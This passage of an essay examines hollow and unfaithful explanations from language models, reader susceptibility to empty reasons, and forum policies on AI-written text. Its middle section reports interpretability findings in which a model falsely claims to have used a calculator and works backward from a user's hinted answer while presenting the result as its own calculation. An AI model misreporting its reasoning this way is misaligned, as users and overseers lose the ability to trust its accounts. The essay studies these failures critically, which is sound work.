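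Suppose the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.90, because many web pages define a haiku. The odds then rise by a factor of only 1.1, which raises a reader's confidence in the model from 50% to 52%. The definition would be much stronger evidence coming from a child who had never seen it written down, because she could hardly produce it by accident. This reasoning has limits even with people. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren’t people* points out that exams favour those who are good at exams.

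The same calculation is a reason to be careful about applying these results to newer models. The models in the study could define far more concepts than they could use. A model that used concepts more reliably would also define them well, so its definitions alone would not reveal the improvement.

### Looking for the inference

A critic could say that no explanation from a model reflects any reasoning. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stochastic Nature and Abductive Appearance of Large Language Models*, compare models' output with abduction, inferring a hypothesis because it would explain what one has observed. They argue that text-completion models rely on learned associations and do not make such inferences, though the text can look as if they did. They add that interface design often strengthens this impression.

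It is hard to settle this from the text, because an inference and a well-learned association can produce the same words. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the inference inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a substitute network to imitate the model's internal calculations with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognizable, such as Texas.
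2. For one prompt, trace which features influenced one another and the answer.
3. Suppress or exchange those features in the original model and see whether its answer changes as the trace predicts.

Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model wrote "Austin". The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which promoted "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly, so the model used both a two-step inference and a simple association.

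A medical example comes closer to abduction. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain under the ribs on the right, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the model's features for it were active, as were its features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

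Floridi and colleagues could reply that this is only a longer chain of learned associations, and perhaps it is. But the chain ran from symptoms to a possible cause and then to a symptom that would help confirm it, and changing the middle of the chain changed the result. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which processes to call "inference".

Another medical case was less clear. A man of 45 had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model recommended asking about chest pain. It gave the sensible rationale that the answer would change the diagnosis and might reveal a life-threatening condition. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the trace whether the model had weighed the two likely diagnoses or whether the danger had influenced its choice. A doctor reading the two recommendations would have found both well reasoned.

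The method also gives some reason not to generalize from GPT-4o's failed rhymes. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it began the line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and it then wrote a line to end in "rabbit". The researchers found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

### When a model explains its own answer

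When a user asks a chatbot how it reached an answer, the explanation is about the chatbot itself, unlike an explanation of why bread goes stale. It can therefore be wrong about how the model produced the answer. A faithful explanation describes that process correctly.

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. Lindsey and colleagues found that it had used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together these give 95. But when they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

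Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to calculate and to explain calculations in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating its training text, in which people explain addition by describing carrying. Nothing in that text describes the two routes the model itself uses to add, which developed as training adjusted its internal numbers.

The model's explanation of addition is correct and complete, and a child could still use it to add other numbers, but it is false as a description of the model.

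Models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the same question of faithfulness arises there. Lindsey and colleagues contrast three cases:

- **Faithful reasoning.** The model needed the square root of 0.64. The trace showed it working out the square root of 64, as its written steps implied.
- **Bullshitting.** The model needed the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation.
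- **Motivated reasoning.** The model needed the same cosine, but the user had mentioned getting 4 as the final answer. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine.

Lindsey and colleagues use the word "bullshitting" in Frankfurt's sense. The third case seems to be bullshit in that sense too, since what the model wrote depended on the user's hint and not on the cosine. The cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, so 0.8 is quite close, but only because the user's 4 was close. When the researchers changed the hint, the model's reasoning arrived at the new number instead. In the square root problem, changing the hint sometimes made the model hesitate, but it still answered correctly.

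The middle case is the least certain of the three. The trace is incomplete, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have done something they could not see, such as favouring numbers near 1 or −1 because cosines often fall there. The claim about the calculator is false whatever the trace shows, and it might have been a lie if the model represented the fact that it had no calculator.

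*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that matching a model's internal parts to everyday psychological categories is too fragile a method by itself, and that researchers should combine it with demanding tests of behaviour in varied settings. This warning rightly applies to a label like "bullshitting". The finding about motivated reasoning is more secure because changing the hints tests behaviour, and anyone could repeat that test without looking inside the model.

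These cases show that faithful and unfaithful explanations both occur, but not how often each occurs. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying view of the mechanism for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. They also had a good idea of what they would find in the three mathematical cases before they began.

An older kind of test requires no access to the inside of a model. In 2023 experiments discussed in Amii's *Unreliable narrators*, Lanham and colleagues let a model write out its reasoning, then cut off the end or inserted a mistake and had the model continue from there. These changes often caused large drops in accuracy, especially on difficult problems, so the answers depended partly on the written reasoning.

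This is good evidence that written reasoning can affect the answer, but it is not quite evidence that the reasoning is faithful. In the cosine problem, the model used the 0.8 it had written, so changing that number would probably have changed the answer. But the written steps left out where the 0.8 came from. The test also can't apply to an explanation that comes after the answer, as with 36 + 59, because changing the explanation can't alter an answer the model has already given.

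Woodward's account of explanation suggests a more general test. An explanation of a model's answer implies what the answer would have been in other circumstances, and researchers can create some of those circumstances and check. If the model's reasoning about the cosine had been faithful, the user's hint would have made no difference to its answer. Passing one such test is limited evidence of faithfulness, since a model could be faithful about the hint and wrong about the arithmetic.

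### A proof without an explanation

So far the explanations have been better than the ability or the process behind them. Mathematics now provides a striking example of the opposite.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, in a language called Lean, which lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day. According to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), they relied on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier for judging AI-generated proofs in Lean:

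1. Is the statement the right one? Experts had already vetted the version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file.
3. Does the code prove that statement and no other? Two independent programs compared what it proves with the statement in Mathlib and found them identical.
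4. Is the proof valid? Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the first day's checks at MIT, which Sutherland ran with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. All 175,187 parts of the proof compiled without errors, and its main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms matter because anyone could "prove" the hypothesis in Lean by adding it as an axiom.

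The checks make this proof much better evidence of ability than a definition of a haiku. No web page contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to repeat. A persuasive style helped Wen and colleagues' models argue for wrong answers, but it couldn't have helped here, because a checking program rejects any step that doesn't follow. A model without mathematical ability would have practically no chance of producing 17 million valid lines.

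However, the proof did not explain to anyone why the Riemann hypothesis is true. KIberblick reported on 22 November that nobody had yet understood the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities said in a statement that they had full confidence in it and looked forward to work that would help explain its new ideas. Mathematicians evidently want more than certainty, such as knowing which idea the proof mainly depends on, or which assumptions one could change without losing the result.

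The proof contains every link, so it isn't hollow, but it has too many links for a reader to follow. The shopkeeper's sentence was one she could follow at once, but she found no links in it. The proof was also never meant as an explanation. If a chatbot wrote a page of English about why the proof works, Lean could not check that page, and it could be as hollow as any other.

### Work with no answer key

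Most explanations are more like that page than like the proof, because no program can check them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has tested models on this kind of work by giving them tasks that its own staff do. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a round in October 2026 with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) held the results to the standards Epoch expects of people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

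Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models do better on ordinary benchmarks. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty to show progress over earlier models, not to compare models with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train a model for the benchmark, much as schools prepare pupils for a particular exam. This is the concern about keystones on a larger scale, since a high score that was good evidence of some wider ability in a person may not be good evidence of it in a model.

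Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six newer models tested met the standard for employees, even though two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of capabilities. In the research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings.

That weakness matters for explanation. A research article may report ten results correctly and still omit the one that matters. The shopkeeper's answer failed similarly because it didn't single out a cause. Choosing among true statements takes a different ability from producing them, and a reader can't infer that a writer has it just because each sentence is sound.

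The results from Epoch don't conflict with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A proof has an exact goal, and a program can check whether the model has reached it, but nobody can specify the key finding of a new study in advance. The standard was also high and came from a single employer. A model can fall short of a professional researcher and still explain a good deal, and 11 tasks are too few to show what models can do in other kinds of work.

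### Three separate faults

An explanation from a model can therefore go wrong in three ways that people often confuse. The text may lack a component of an explanation. The model may lack the ability that the text suggests. Or, if the explanation is about the model's own answer, it may not match how the model produced that answer. Each can happen without the others, as the table shows. The table's first example is invented.

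| Example | Components in the text | Ability in the model | Match with the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked how it got 95 from 36 + 59, a model replies: "I combined the numbers." | Missing | Present | Present, as far as it goes |
| GPT-4o explains the ABAB rhyme scheme but fails to rhyme | Present | Missing in that task | Does not arise |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 correctly and describes carrying the 1 | Present | Present | Missing |

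The second row needs two qualifications. GPT-4o's text stated a rule and did not explain an event, but it was useful in the way a good explanation is, because a reader could use it to tell which verses fit the scheme and how to fix one that doesn't. The ability to rhyme was also only partly missing, because GPT-4o seemed able to recognize that its words did not rhyme. Rhyming involves at least two abilities, producing rhymes and recognizing them, and most abilities that people credit a model with after reading a good explanation can probably be divided in a similar way.

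Each fault requires a different kind of evidence. A reader who knows enough about the subject can check the text itself for missing components. To test the ability, she has to set new tasks, preferably ones whose answers the model could not have copied. Testing the match requires changing the circumstances or looking inside the model, and a single user can do only a little of this, such as asking again with a different hint. The Bullshit Index measures a separate property, whether a model's claims depend on what it represents as true.

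Which fault matters most depends on what the reader wants to do. Suppose the shopkeeper gives a chatbot her accounts, and it recommends closing on Mondays because Monday's takings don't cover the wages. She can check that claim against the accounts. If it is true, it is a good reason to close, even if the recommendation came from some other pattern in the figures. But if she plans to let the chatbot set her opening hours every month without checking, she needs to know what its recommendations depend on, and she may not learn that from the reason it gave.

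## Can readers tell, and what rules have followed?

A hollow explanation does little harm if the reader notices that it is hollow. The shopkeeper noticed, because she still had no idea why her customers had left. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists began studying how easily people fail to notice hollow explanations, and their best-known experiment involves a photocopier.

### "Because I have to make copies"

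Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a university in New York. Just before they put in their money, an experimenter asked to go first. Some heard no reason, some heard "because I have to make copies", and some heard "because I'm in a rush". The second request has the form of an explanation, but everyone at a photocopier has to make copies, so it gives no reason why this person should go first. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. These are the shares who agreed:

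| Favour | No reason | "I have to make copies" | "I'm in a rush" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a favour if they are given any reason, and that they start to think about the reason only when agreeing takes some effort.

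The first half of this result became famous, and popular books now cite it to show that "because" is a magic word. But the groups asked for a small favour had 15 or 16 people each, so the gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of only five people. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), puts the standard error of that difference at 14 percentage points. Across small and large favours combined, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11 points. Gelman argues that such noisy data hardly support the popular claim, though he does not say it is wrong.

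Folkes tried a partial replication in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). In one study, 82 people at photocopiers agreed to a request less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result, though Folkes had not used exactly the same requests. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is probably true but a much weaker claim than the one in the popular books.

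The experiment also measured only whether people agreed to a request. Some may have let a stranger copy five pages out of politeness, without thinking the reason explained anything.

### Adding brain scans to an explanation

Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked people to judge explanations directly, and *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes and repeats the design. One of the 18 findings to be explained was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some participants also read a detail that added nothing to either explanation: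 brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobe known to be involved in self-knowledge.

Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students of neuroscience and 48 experts, who rated the explanations from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred the good explanations. But the irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, though not to experts. The experts rated good explanations lower when they included the irrelevant neuroscience.

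This result has held up better than the photocopier result. In experiments with 385 students, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of both good and circular explanations, while brain scans added no further appeal. Väth and colleagues cite a later analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but reliable effect among laypeople.

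In Väth and colleagues' own online study, 430 people with anything from no school diploma to a professorship in neuroscience gave 1,624 ratings. The neuroscience again appealed mainly to those with less expertise. More surprisingly, good explanations scored only 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20, and experts were not significantly better than others at telling the two apart. Some people with years in academia gave a mere restatement two or three points out of three. The researchers had hoped to recruit 1,000 people, so they may have missed a modest advantage for experts. In another study they cite, the gap was much wider, with experts giving good explanations 1.53 and bad ones −0.66.

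These bad explanations are hollow in a strict sense, since they contain no factor or link beyond the finding itself. The studies therefore suggest that people do notice hollowness on average, but not very reliably, and that technical language makes it harder for beginners. Other decorations may have a similar effect. According to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also prefer explanations that are longer, that name more causes, or that add an empty label for the thing to be explained. Molière's "dormitive virtue" was a label of this kind. (One of the two studies cited there for the preference for length is the photocopier experiment, in which nobody rated an explanation.)

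In 2015, Pennycook and colleagues went further. They assembled impressive words into grammatical sentences with no discernible meaning and asked people how profound the sentences were. Väth and colleagues report that less reflective people, and those with weaker verbal and numerical skills, were more likely to find such text meaningful. The sentences were closer to Cohen's unclarifiable texts than to the shopkeeper's clear answer, so someone who sees through them might still accept a plain sentence about market conditions.

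### Machines that reward form

Some programs that mark essays have done worse than any of these readers. Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, had exposed the failings of several such programs. According to the blog post *ChatGPT vs. BABEL*, the companies that sold them answered that an expert writer might fool the software but an ordinary student could not. Perelman and his team responded by building a program less intelligent than any student, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, which turned a few keywords into fluent gibberish. An essay on isolationism, Europe and war included the sentence "War is the most inappropriately eventual trope of mankind." Most of the marking programs gave BABEL's essays high marks.

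The blogger recently gave some of BABEL's old output to the free version of ChatGPT. It praised one paragraph's "strong philosophical ambition" but said that several words made the meaning unclear. It suggested replacing "expedited" with "eradicated" in BABEL's claim that warfare would never be "expedited", and pointed out that brains do not receive neutrinos. The blogger concludes that a chatbot cannot tell human expression from an imitation of it. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a few trials in which ChatGPT did object to the words that made no sense. Its more interesting mistake was that it treated the text as if the writer had meant something, and supplied a meaning. The rewritten paragraph reads quite well, so a teacher would be less likely to notice that nobody had meant any of it.

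Automated marking matters for chatbots too, because in RLHF a reward model scores their answers. Shaib and colleagues cite 2026 research that found reward models overvalue length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A reward for vagueness would help explain why a chatbot writes about "a complex interplay" when someone asks about her shop.

### How people read a model's explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured what explanations do to readers' confidence. Each of their 301 participants saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a language model's answer and, usually, an explanation. They then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues scored how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones with

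AUC = P(estimate for a random right answer > estimate for a random wrong answer),

which is 0.5 for somebody who can't tell at all and 1 for somebody who always can. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The probabilities that the models themselves assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models thus contained information about which answers to trust, and very little of it reached the reader.

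A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. For some questions, participants read no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People trusted the answers more when the explanations were longer, but they became no better at judging which answers were correct. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

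The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and most participants knew little about the subjects. The explanations were not necessarily hollow, either. One included the correct point that two carts which collide and stick together must move at the same velocity. So the experiment shows that longer explanations raise confidence in people who cannot check an answer, but not quite that these people fail to notice when an explanation is empty.

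People did respond sensibly to the model's wording, trusting "I am not sure" less than "I am somewhat sure", and that less than "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This supports DeVilling's idea that a model should word its answers as strongly as its evidence allows. However, the wording did not help people answer the questions themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

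More explanation doesn't always increase trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) concerns software that chooses its actions by explicit rules about beliefs, desires and intentions, not a language model. People who received full explanations of its choices trusted it less than people who received none. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too long or too complex. People trusted the software more when they received shorter explanations of why it had done one thing rather than another, and in this case the software deserved that trust.

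### Whether editors agree

Shaib and colleagues had three professional copy-editors mark the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers for slop. The editors agreed little on whether a text was slop overall. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Gwet's AC₁, which is more reliable when a label is rare, was 0.07 to 0.21. Yet the editors mostly highlighted the same passages, with an overlap between 0.64 and 0.80. They seem to have noticed the same weak spots but disagreed about whether these spoiled the whole text.

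The editors' agreement on low density, the fault closest to hollowness, was 0.17 by kappa and 0.55 by AC₁. The higher figure is encouraging, given how little the untrained participants in *Machine Bullshit* agreed about "empty rhetoric", although that study used a third measure. The editors had a written guide and several rounds of discussion, so agreement about emptiness may depend a good deal on whether people first settle what they are looking for.

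Language models did poorly with the same guide. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labeled between 3% and 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labeled about a third. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one fault at a time, it marked passages in 80% of the news articles, close to the editors' 82%, but mostly different passages from theirs.

Some readers do much better at the related task of recognizing AI-generated text. Shaib and colleagues mention that some people who know such text very well can recognize it reliably, even without training. But knowing that a chatbot wrote a text doesn't settle whether the text has any substance. A reader might correctly guess that a chatbot wrote the sentence about cold and the structure of bread, and also the scientist's answer if a chatbot had written it.

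### Checks a reader can make

A reader who isn't an expert can test an explanation by asking for a prediction, changing the case to see whether the same words still fit, or asking what would count against the claim. The chatbot's sentence about cold and bread fails all three tests.

Researchers have tested something close to the first two checks. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of a question, first without seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then after seeing it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but the share of correct predictions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance. They improved most, by six percentage points, when the new question changed the context. When the new question reversed an assumption in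 the original, they predicted 40% of the answers correctly even with the explanation.

The participants were predicting a model's behaviour, which isn't quite the same as reading about bread, so they may have reasoned well from an explanation that was not faithful, like Claude's account of how it adds. The experiment still illustrates why it is worth making a prediction explicit and then checking it. The participants felt they understood far more than before, and only the comparison with GPT-4's actual answers showed that they didn't.

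Researchers have tested less directly whether it helps to ask what would count against a claim. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true with the help of either retrieved passages, a model's one-sided explanation, or a contrastive explanation, which gives the case for and against the claim. People were overconfident when they judged wrongly, with an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who read contrastive explanations were less confident than those who read retrieved passages, whether their judgments were right or wrong, so their lower confidence was not a better sign of error. One-sided explanations also lowered confidence compared with retrieved passages, so the effect did not depend on seeing the opposing case.

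People who took more time were not much more accurate in that study either. The correlation between time and accuracy was 0.10 overall. Among people who had only the model's explanation it was −0.54, so those who took longer tended to be less accurate. Taking longer may not have caused the errors, since people may slow down when they are unsure. Still, the result suggests that rereading a persuasive explanation is a poor substitute for testing it.

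None of these experiments tested whether people who routinely use such checks get better at noticing hollow explanations. Väth and colleagues have for years used a classroom exercise to make students aware of the problem. Each student rates one explanation of the curse of knowledge, and the class then compares the ratings. Among 887 students, on a scale from −2 to 2, the good explanation averaged 0.83 on its own and 0.28 with irrelevant neuroscience, while the bad ones averaged about zero. These students were less impressed by the neuroscience than Weisberg's novices had been, but they rated only one finding. They also gave their ratings before the lesson, so it remains unknown whether the lesson worked.

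The checks also work better if the reader figures out for herself what the text implies. If she finds that it implies nothing, she has learned something about the text. A chatbot asked for a prediction will supply one, but it may have as little basis as ChatGPT's preference for a raccoon over a frog. Still, if the chatbot makes a new and definite claim, she has something to check.

### Rules for publishing model-written text

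The forum LessWrong, which published TsviBT's argument about testimony, adopted its first policy on text from language models in 2025. It required established users to add significant value to a model's text, leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and vouch for the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. First-time writers could not use a model's text at all. The policy was aimed at text that lacked substance and, by requiring verification, at false text. It was less concerned with who wrote the text, although authors did not have to worry about the quality of a model's text if they put it in a labelled section that readers could skip.

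The policy also included an instruction to avoid typical chatbot style. The moderators later decided that this had amounted to a ban on model-written text, which they had enforced inconsistently. LessWrong's 2026 policy requires authors to put any text that a model wrote or substantially revised into a marked block that names the model. Light editing, code and research done with a model's help are exempt. A program scans each post and rejects it if too much of the unmarked text looks model-written.

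This rule targets undisclosed authorship, so it applies to true and informative paragraphs as well as empty ones. The moderators take their reason from TsviBT but don't rely on the claim that there is no mind behind the text. They think it is bad if a reader asks an author why she is so confident of something and she discovers that she didn't write the sentence and doesn't really believe it.

One moderator partly dissented. He cared less about false statements containing "I" than about an author's implicit promise that each sentence is interesting and worth adding to the conversation. His concern is about substance and is close to Cova's definition of bullshit as something that only seems to be an interesting contribution. Users disagree about the policy's purpose. In *A letter to the editor*, one user says that the policy is in practice about quality and that nobody minds skilful use of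 AI, while another thinks the change ends this approach.

An author who dictates his drafts and has a model tidy them objected that he would have to label several of his most popular posts, and that readers would take the label as a sign of slop. The moderators replied that his posts were fine and that the detection program had given them a score of zero. But one moderator said he was surprised by how badly people, including experienced members, judge whether they stand behind text that a model has edited. Authors can apparently overlook what a fluent sentence commits them to, even when it appears under their own name.

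The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, reports that asking authors to disclose their use of AI failed. Some people added disclosures when they had used AI only for research or not at all, while others opened low-effort generated posts by claiming to have edited them substantially. To address undisclosed authorship, the forum has scanned every post since July 2026 and labelled it with the amount of AI writing it contains. It addresses substance separately by moving low-quality or irrelevant posts off its front page, and it considers text written entirely by AI overwhelmingly likely to fall into that category.

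Detection software can help enforce a rule about authorship, because it estimates whether a model wrote the text. It cannot detect whether an explanation leaves out a step, so it would pass a vague post typed by hand and flag a precise one from a chatbot. LessWrong and the EA Forum therefore still need people to judge quality, and the copy-editors' results suggest that those people will often disagree about borderline posts.

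Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, has a narrower rule for his own work. He writes anything that expresses an opinion or uses the word "I" himself, but he lets a model draft the page that introduces a piece of software. He then removes any sentence such as "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain", because the model has made up the rationale. The code may well be easy to maintain, but the claim about why somebody designed it that way is unsupported, and a reader could not tell this from the page.
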